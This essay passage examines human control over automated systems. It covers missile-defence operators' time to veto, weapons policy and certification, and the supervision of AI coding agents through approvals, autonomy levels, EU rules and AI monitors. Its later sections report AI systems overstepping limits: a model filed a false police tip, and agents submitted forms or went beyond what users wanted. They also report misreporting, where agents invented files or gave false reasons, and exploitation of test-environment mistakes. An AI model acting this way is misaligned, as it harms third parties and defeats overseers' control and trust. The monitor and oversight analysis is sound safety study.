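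2. **Compatible pictures of the situation.** The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task, of their surroundings and of each other's limits.
3. **Matching ability, authority and responsibility.** People are responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control.
4. **Links to responsible people.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows that they are responsible for it, and investigators can later find the decisions behind any outcome.

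Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four necessary but not sufficient. They give no measures, because these depend on the system and its setting, and they leave open how much control is enough. A buyer has to specify that in numbers. The table shows how the buyer of an air-defence battery might do this, using invented pass marks.

| Requirement | Example of a pass mark | Test with real crews |
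|---|---|---|
| Time | Operators respond before launch in 95 of 100 attempts | Insert wrong labels without warning late in a long simulated shift |
| Information | In 9 of 10 checks, operators know what a label is based on, what the battery will do next and whether it is inside its approved domain | Freeze the simulator at random moments and ask |
| Authority | Everyone who answers for a function can change or stop it without asking permission | Have each person do so in turn, with one radio link down |
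| Skill | Crews catch 8 of 10 wrong labels and block no more than 1 in 50 real missiles | Include faults that were not in the training, and repeat the test six months later |
| Workload | Crews still meet the other pass marks with four tracks at once | Add tracks until performance falls |

The information test draws on the first two properties. The other tests draw on the third, because time, skill and workload all limit what a person can control. The fourth requires a check of the records as well as a crew test. An auditor could pick ten engagements from the exercise, find out who chose the settings behind each one, and ask those people whether they knew they would answer for the result.

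The skill requirement has to count both missed wrong labels and wrongly blocked launches, since a crew that blocked every launch would catch every wrong label. To be 95 per cent confident that operators respond in time in at least 95 per cent of cases, testers need 59 successes in a row, or 92 successes and one failure. The tests also need many crews, because repeated attempts by one crew are weaker evidence: after the first wrong label, its members will be looking for the next.

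### Does the operator have time to use a veto?

In a hypothetical engagement, a battery detects a missile at 40 kilometres, closing at 700 metres per second. The interceptor must launch before the missile is within 14 kilometres. The missile takes 37 seconds to cover the 26 kilometres between those points, and the software needs 8 of those seconds to classify it. Even if the battery waits until the last moment to launch, the operator has only 29 seconds to veto.

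Suppose an average operator takes 6 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to work out what is happening, 12 to check the label against other evidence and 5 to act. The veto then takes 35 seconds, which is 6 seconds too long. The veto is therefore only nominal, even though the display shows it and the button works.

The operator's response times vary around the average. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the operator will respond before the launch about 12 per cent of the time. The table compares some remedies, assuming this spread stays the same.

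| Change to the battery | Operator in time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | |
| Software classifies in 2 seconds instead of 8 | 51% | Less evidence behind each label |
| Display puts the other evidence beside the label, which halves checking time | 51% | Designers must know what operators need to compare |
| Alert sounds at detection, so the operator gets ready while the software classifies | 67% | More alerts about harmless objects |
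| New display and earlier alert together | 95% | Both of the above |
| Radar detects the missile at 50 kilometres | 95% | A better radar or a forward position |

The new display and the earlier alert together help as much as ten more kilometres of radar range. Making the software four times as fast does little by itself, although a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the increase.

Operators can also cut their average response time to 23 seconds by not checking. They then respond before launch 89 per cent of the time, a higher rate than most of the remedies achieve. A buyer who tested only response time would reward operators for approving whatever the software proposed, so the same crews also have to pass the skill test in the same exercise. If they respond in time in 95 per cent of cases and recognise 80 per cent of wrong labels, they stop about 76 per cent of mistaken launches.

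Requiring approval instead of allowing a veto would not give the operator more time. In the unimproved battery, approval would come too late for 88 per cent of real missiles, so the battery would not fire at them.

Against a missile twice as fast, the operator would have under 11 seconds after classification, and none of the changes to the display or the alert would be enough. Patriot crews in 2003 may have had about as little time. In such cases people have to exercise control earlier. Besides supervision during use, Puscas describes limiting the weapon itself, for example the types of target it may engage, and limiting where it operates. A commander could allow automatic fire only at tracks above a certain speed, and only in sectors closed to friendly aircraft.

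### Coactive design

Any good engineer might think of the earlier alert and the new display, but *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a systematic way to look for such improvements. Designers break a job into tasks and list what each requires, such as a sensor, a piece of knowledge or a decision. They then rate everyone who might do the task, human or machine, as able to do it, able but unreliable, able only with help, or unable. They also rate how the others could help: not at all, by supplying something essential, by making the result more reliable, or by making the work more efficient.

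These ratings show which kinds of help are worth supporting. For each one, the designers work out what must be observable, predictable and directable. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot, built for an earlier project, that could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could tell from a picture, so the person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask reliably before continuing, and the answer had to change what the robot did. The robot's designer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question.

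The next table applies the method to the imaginary battery.

| Task | Software | Possible help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | Able | None in the time available | Nothing more |
| Classify it | Able but unreliable when an aircraft does not reply | The operator can compare the track with flight plans | The operator sees what evidence is missing, knows when the label may change and can correct it |
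| Know which friendly aircraft are due | Unable | Headquarters has to supply this | The crew sees how old the flight plan is, and headquarters can close a corridor to fire |
| Launch | Able | The operator can stop a mistake | A countdown shows when the battery will fire, and one action stops it |

The software classifies, but the table also specifies how the operator can improve the result, which a designer who simply allocated functions might not do. The third row identifies a need that changing the operator's console alone could not meet. The method does not call for as much information as possible, since Johnson and colleagues warn that too much can be as harmful as too little.

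Johnson's team tried the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. The organisers restricted communication to encourage teams to make the robot more autonomous. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for communicating more and designed its system around cooperation between robot and operator. The team came first with 52 points, and the runner-up had 39.

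The team first automated picking up the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. Attempts kept failing because the robot could not check its grip and the operator could not intervene. The team then let the operator preview each step and change, repeat or skip it. In the contest's five hose runs, the operator used 50 such sequences. Half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight.

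The operator used a convenient on-screen tool for 99 per cent of the commands that moved the robot's arms. The other 1 per cent controlled individual joints, and without them the team would have failed three of the five runs. A manager looking for savings might well have removed the joint control because it was used so rarely.

The contest did not test coactive design against another method with the same programmers and robot, so the team's skill may explain the win better than the method does. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Their operator also had up to 30 minutes for each run and could try again after a mistake. The recoveries are good evidence for keeping people able to intervene in slow work, but they provide little evidence about a veto that has to arrive within 29 seconds.

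### What the US directive requires

The current US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard differs from meaningful human control, and the directive turns it into rules on interfaces, testing and training.

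The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will perform. This requirement addresses the kind of mode confusion that may have led to the second Patriot shootdown. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

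Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. They must also show that it completes an engagement within the time and area its users intended, and otherwise stops or prompts an operator for more input. The armed services must develop training and tactics for each system. A senior official oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts that do not use AI, and works with the AI office on testable requirements for the department's AI principles.

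These interface rules contain no times or error rates. The imaginary battery could have a clear display, a status light and a well-labelled veto button, and still give its operator 6 seconds less than they need. A lenient tester could pass it for having these three features, while a strict one could fail it because the rules' stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about targets.

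The battery might also avoid the directive's most demanding review. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they engage only objects and not people. The exemption is reasonable because these weapons protect lives and have a narrow job. But the supervision that helps justify it is hardest to provide during such attacks. Before granting the exemption, officials could ask for the results of a timed crew test.

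Puscas warns that people may take "readily understandable" to mean simple. A screen that shows only the word "hostile" is simple because it hides the complexity the operator has to deal with. The 2023 directive partly addresses this concern by calling for technology that the relevant people can examine and explain. Scharre (2023) identifies this clause as new and connects it with the spread of deep learning. But explanations take time to read. If one adds 5 seconds in the imaginary battery, it has to save at least 5 seconds of checking or improve the operator's decisions enough to justify the delay.

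A good display is not enough on its own. One expert told Puscas that after a long quiet period it is hard to make sense of sudden events "no matter how good the interface is". British defence researchers have suggested keeping operators mentally engaged by giving them something to search for, such as anomalies. Mica Endsley, the engineer who defends levels of automation, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks. Prompts to check the system's status would show up as activity in a log, but would not necessarily give operators anything meaningful to do.

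If software keeps learning after training, the crew may have practised with a system that no longer behaves the same way. The Department of Defense requires the services to monitor for changes that call for new tests. Those changes should also invalidate the crew's test results. Otherwise an army may keep relying on a pass that its operators earned with different software.

Nordic Defence Sector reports that NATO's Science and Technology Organization has published a model of how control methods interact. Studying these interactions is sensible because, in the time budget, two modest changes can succeed together when neither is enough alone.

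### Should people certify the weapon instead?

Cummings thinks meaningful human control is the wrong concept to start from. In a 2019 article that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite, she called it ill-defined and proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. People would decide from test results whether a weapon was good enough to use, rather than try to control each use.

The time available for decisions supports the case for exercising human control through certification rather than through an operator. When a missile arrives too fast for an operator to veto the weapon's response, the operator adds nothing except someone to blame, while a certifier can study thousands of simulated engagements without hurrying. Experiments in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone also support this case. If a weapon makes fewer mistakes without an operator, requiring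 one could lead to deaths.

One objection to certification is that certifiers can vouch only for the conditions they have tested. Suppose they will accept one mistaken launch in 1,000 tracks. To be 95 per cent confident that the weapon meets this standard, they need about 3,000 tracks without a mistake. For the same confidence in each of ten combinations of weather, jamming and air traffic, they need about 30,000, and an enemy can still create a combination they haven't tested. Supporters of certification can answer that certificates should list the conditions they cover and lapse when these change. The directive similarly requires new approval for weapons that go through senior review if their software, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially.

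Somebody then has to judge whether current conditions match those covered by the certificate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately and how well its operators are trained. No certifier can answer these questions years in advance. Certification would therefore move human control from the operator to the commander but could not remove the need for it.

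Certification could also divide knowledge from responsibility, as with the programmers and commanders. The certifier knows the weapon's limits, but the commander chooses the attack and may take the certificate as proof that the weapon is suitable for it. This division may be manageable, as it is in aviation, where pilots rely on engineers and inspectors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that responsibility for an accident may trace back to those engineers and inspectors if they failed in their duties. But pilots must still check that the aircraft will allow them to do what they should, and designers must make that check possible. A certificate that a commander could not understand would fail this standard.

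Other critics would reject certification however well it worked. Some, including the Holy See, believe that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, an objection that test results cannot resolve. Others, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The strength of this second objection depends on how much time is available. Certification is a strong alternative for missile defence, where the operator may not have time to decide, but a weak one for a list of targets that analysts could take another day to examine.

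Governments would also have to agree which weapons need a certificate, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Governments could avoid part of that problem by certifying every weapon whose software helps to choose targets, whether or not a person approves the strike. For weapons with an operator, the certificate should cover the crew as well as the machine, because a certifier who assumed that the imaginary battery's operator would respond in time would be wrong 88 per cent of the time.

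## What follows for people who supervise AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents usually have more time for each decision than a missile crew, but they have far more decisions to make. Programmers are the main users so far. For example, when a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, it searches the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result, choosing most of these steps itself. The AI company Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

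The agent may stop before a risky step and ask its user for approval. As it works, it produces a long record of its reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. When it finishes, the user reviews the result, often as a list of changed lines of code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user is also trying to get their own work done, and that the record grows faster than anyone can read it. Some people supervise several agents at once. An engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions going and checks on them when he needs to.

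### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Claude Code originally asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to a later count. Anthropic worries that constant requests cause approval fatigue.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 per cent of commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 per cent of them. To measure attention, researchers have to plant commands that users should reject.

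Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work on code in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals also show how much the testers' mistakes overlapped with auto mode's.

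| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, 943 commands would have been stopped, only six more than with auto mode alone. If testers and auto mode had made mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, so testers were especially likely to miss the commands that auto mode also missed.

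The testers were not protecting their own projects, and programmers protecting their own files might check commands more carefully. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

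Many users no longer read permission requests because they have turned them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Experienced users give the agent more freedom than beginners, who approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

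People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code proposes before starting work. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users are also better placed to judge them, because a plan concerns what they want, while a command often raises a technical question about side effects. This fits the advice from Onnasch's team to keep people involved in choosing what to do.

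### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's ironies to agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users become worse at spotting mistakes because they get less practice at the work an agent does for them and because approving a stream of routine steps becomes a habit.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train AI models partly on people's reactions, so if tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training may reward such plans, and users will then examine the next ones even less. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

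| Claim | Main support | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop checking requests carefully | Users' own accounts; Anthropic's experiment with planted commands | Fairly strong for routine requests |
| Users rely on unsafe short cuts | Interviews with experienced developers, who trusted an agent's plan to match its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed tests | Reasonable, but it does not show how common this is |
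| Users lose skills they need for oversight | Research on other automation and AI use, including brain activity in people writing essays with AI | Indirect |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Findings that users prefer AI that flatters them | Conjecture; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" |

Mitchell and colleagues give no measurements of how much coding skill people lose by using agents. Researchers could test for this loss by asking developers to find planted faults in code without AI help, before and after six months of using an agent, and comparing their results with those of developers who worked without one. Until then, a temporary lapse of attention is easy to confuse with a lasting loss of skill. The two need different remedies, since a break may restore attention but not skill.

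One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. Anthropic's figures suggest that users do adapt, but partly by giving up the approvals that were supposed to protect them.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels based on the user's role.

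| Level | User's role | How the work is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action |
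| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and press an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do. That answers part of Bradshaw and colleagues' objection that people use "autonomy" both for what a machine can do and for what it is allowed to do.

The objection that one machine can be at several levels of automation still applies. The engineer with several sessions lets the agent write code without asking him, but reviews each step when its work affects other teams. He is close to an observer for the first task and an approver for the second, with the same agent on the same day.

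The levels also don't show whether the user's role is real. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approval can become a rubber stamp, and that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent. Yet *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher ones. A company could get lighter controls by adding an approval button that its staff press without reading the request. The approver doesn't have to be human, because Feng and colleagues count an AI that gives an agent a task as its user.

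Rival scales add to the confusion. In one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects, "consultant" means an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, while in another it means a user whom the agent consults as it leads the work.

Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent operates. To find that level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help, then gradually add human involvement until it succeeded often enough. A weak agent that never asked for help would need a lot of it to pass, so this test would place it at a low level, which is a sensible limit on how much freedom to give it. But the certificate is also supposed to guarantee how the agent behaves, and this agent would still act without asking for help. An evaluator would have to check separately whether it stops when it should.

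### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act starts from the people who oversee a system rather than from its level. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

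- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

None of these duties applies yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that changes to the law in July 2026 gave organisations more time. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, which include some in hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether Article 14 covers an agent will depend largely on what the agent is used for. It will probably cover one that ranks job applicants, but not one that only edits a company's website.

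The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn overseers, for example, but their employer decides how many cases they must review in an hour. Article 14 allows measures that the employer carries out, but the provider has to identify them first.

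Regulators also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. An agent with permission requests, a warning about automation bias and a stop button could pass a checklist even if its users approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. A test that planted such commands would expose the problem. Routine approval would also not satisfy Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14.

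### Can oversight become better work?

People may also oversee badly because the work is dull or seems pointless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade too generously. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers.

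A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), tested some of these ideas in a real job by following eight university tutors for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 statistics students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on its behaviour. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

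In the ninth week the researchers changed the tutors' screens and revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tutors could filter conversations and choose which to review | Most valued the control and found the work more interesting |
| Tutors could share conversations with one another | They gained a sense of community |
| Tutors received comments on their feedback | At least one valued this but wanted comments more often |
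| The assistant's instructions changed in response to feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work, but still doubted that their feedback mattered from week to week |

The researchers concluded that no interface can compensate if overseers' feedback doesn't affect the system's behaviour. The study involved eight tutors and made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much each change helped. It also examined the tutors' experience rather than how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. A filter could even make oversight worse if tutors chose interesting conversations and left dull ones with serious mistakes unread, so an employer might assign some conversations at random.

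Several tutors said they learned from reviewing the conversations. This is slight evidence that overseeing doesn't always wear people down, and it suggests the effect depends on how employers design the job.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. An employer can plant these errors during ordinary work, because software can stop a planted command from running. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that recording how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance instead of improving oversight.

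### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case when it had none.

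Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the delay unacceptable and stressed that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026).

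The incident illustrates that a complete record gives little protection if nobody reads the right part of it. If a company runs 100,000 test tasks a day and each record takes a minute to read, reading them all would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. Even someone who read the right record could have missed the problem if they checked only whether the model had completed its task, because the model completed it by sending the form.

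In another incident Anderson describes, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. A block on submitting forms to real websites could have prevented both incidents without anyone watching. In October, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limits the models in advance instead of relying on someone to notice what they do.

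### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Software can read far more records than people can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors searched the records of past tests and found that models had made use of mistakes staff made when setting up the test environments.

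Auto mode monitors an agent during everyday work. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, since users can review such edits later. A fast AI check examines riskier actions, and a slower one re-examines any that the first flags. If the second check also flags an action, auto mode blocks it and the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

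The monitor therefore becomes part of the joint system, and it changes people's work as other automation does.

| Work the monitor takes over | Work it creates for people |
|---|---|
| Checking routine commands | Deciding which servers, accounts and data the agent may use, and keeping those rules up to date |
| Judging whether the user authorised an action | Giving instructions precise enough for the monitor to interpret |
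| Searching records for known kinds of trouble | Investigating alerts, and sampling records that raised none |
| Sending the agent to look for a safer way | Taking over after repeated blocks, when the easy solutions have already failed |

Anthropic tested an early version of the monitor on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The monitor missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches", for example, may want it to delete copies of code on their own computer but not those shared with colleagues. Klein and colleagues would call this a failure of common ground, and better knowledge of dangerous commands would not fix it.

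The monitor also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. If agents took 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 was dangerous, the monitor would at these rates stop 83 dangerous actions, miss 17 and block about 400 harmless ones. About five in six blocks would be false alarms, and approval fatigue could return if a person had to review them all. Sending most blocked actions back to the agent avoids this, but users then see less of what their agent is attempting.

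In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode caught far more of the commands than the testers did, so replacing routine human approval with a monitor can make an agent safer. Anthropic still advises careful human review for important infrastructure. A flaw in a widely used monitor could also let the same dangerous action through for thousands of users at once, whereas a careless user endangers mainly their own project.

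### How agents differ from weapons

Unlike a missile crew, which cannot call back a missile after it hits an aircraft, people who supervise AI agents can often check work before it takes effect and undo mistakes afterward. A company can hold an email for an hour before sending it, or run new code on a copy of its database. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them hard to undo, and its supervisor has 30 minutes for approvals. Reviewing every action leaves 3.6 seconds for each. If the agent waits for approval only on the ten that are hard to undo, the supervisor has three minutes for each of those.

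However, somebody has to identify the ten correctly, and an agent may think it is changing a test system when it is changing one that other people depend on. Nobody can fully undo a leaked password or a false statement to the police. Even a reversible mistake does lasting harm if other people act on it before anyone notices. Agents that control physical equipment or trade shares may leave people as little time to react as a missile does.

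Another difference is that a supervisor can ask an agent in ordinary language why it did something. This could help answer the questions pilots asked about their automation, such as "What is it doing now?" But the agent's answer may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or concealed failures by inventing files or giving unsupported results.

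Anthropic designed auto mode's monitor to ignore the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but false one could not sway it. The monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and it did worse in tests when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. A human supervisor can still use an explanation to decide what to check. If an agent reports that all the tests passed, its supervisor can rerun them or look for the results in the log.
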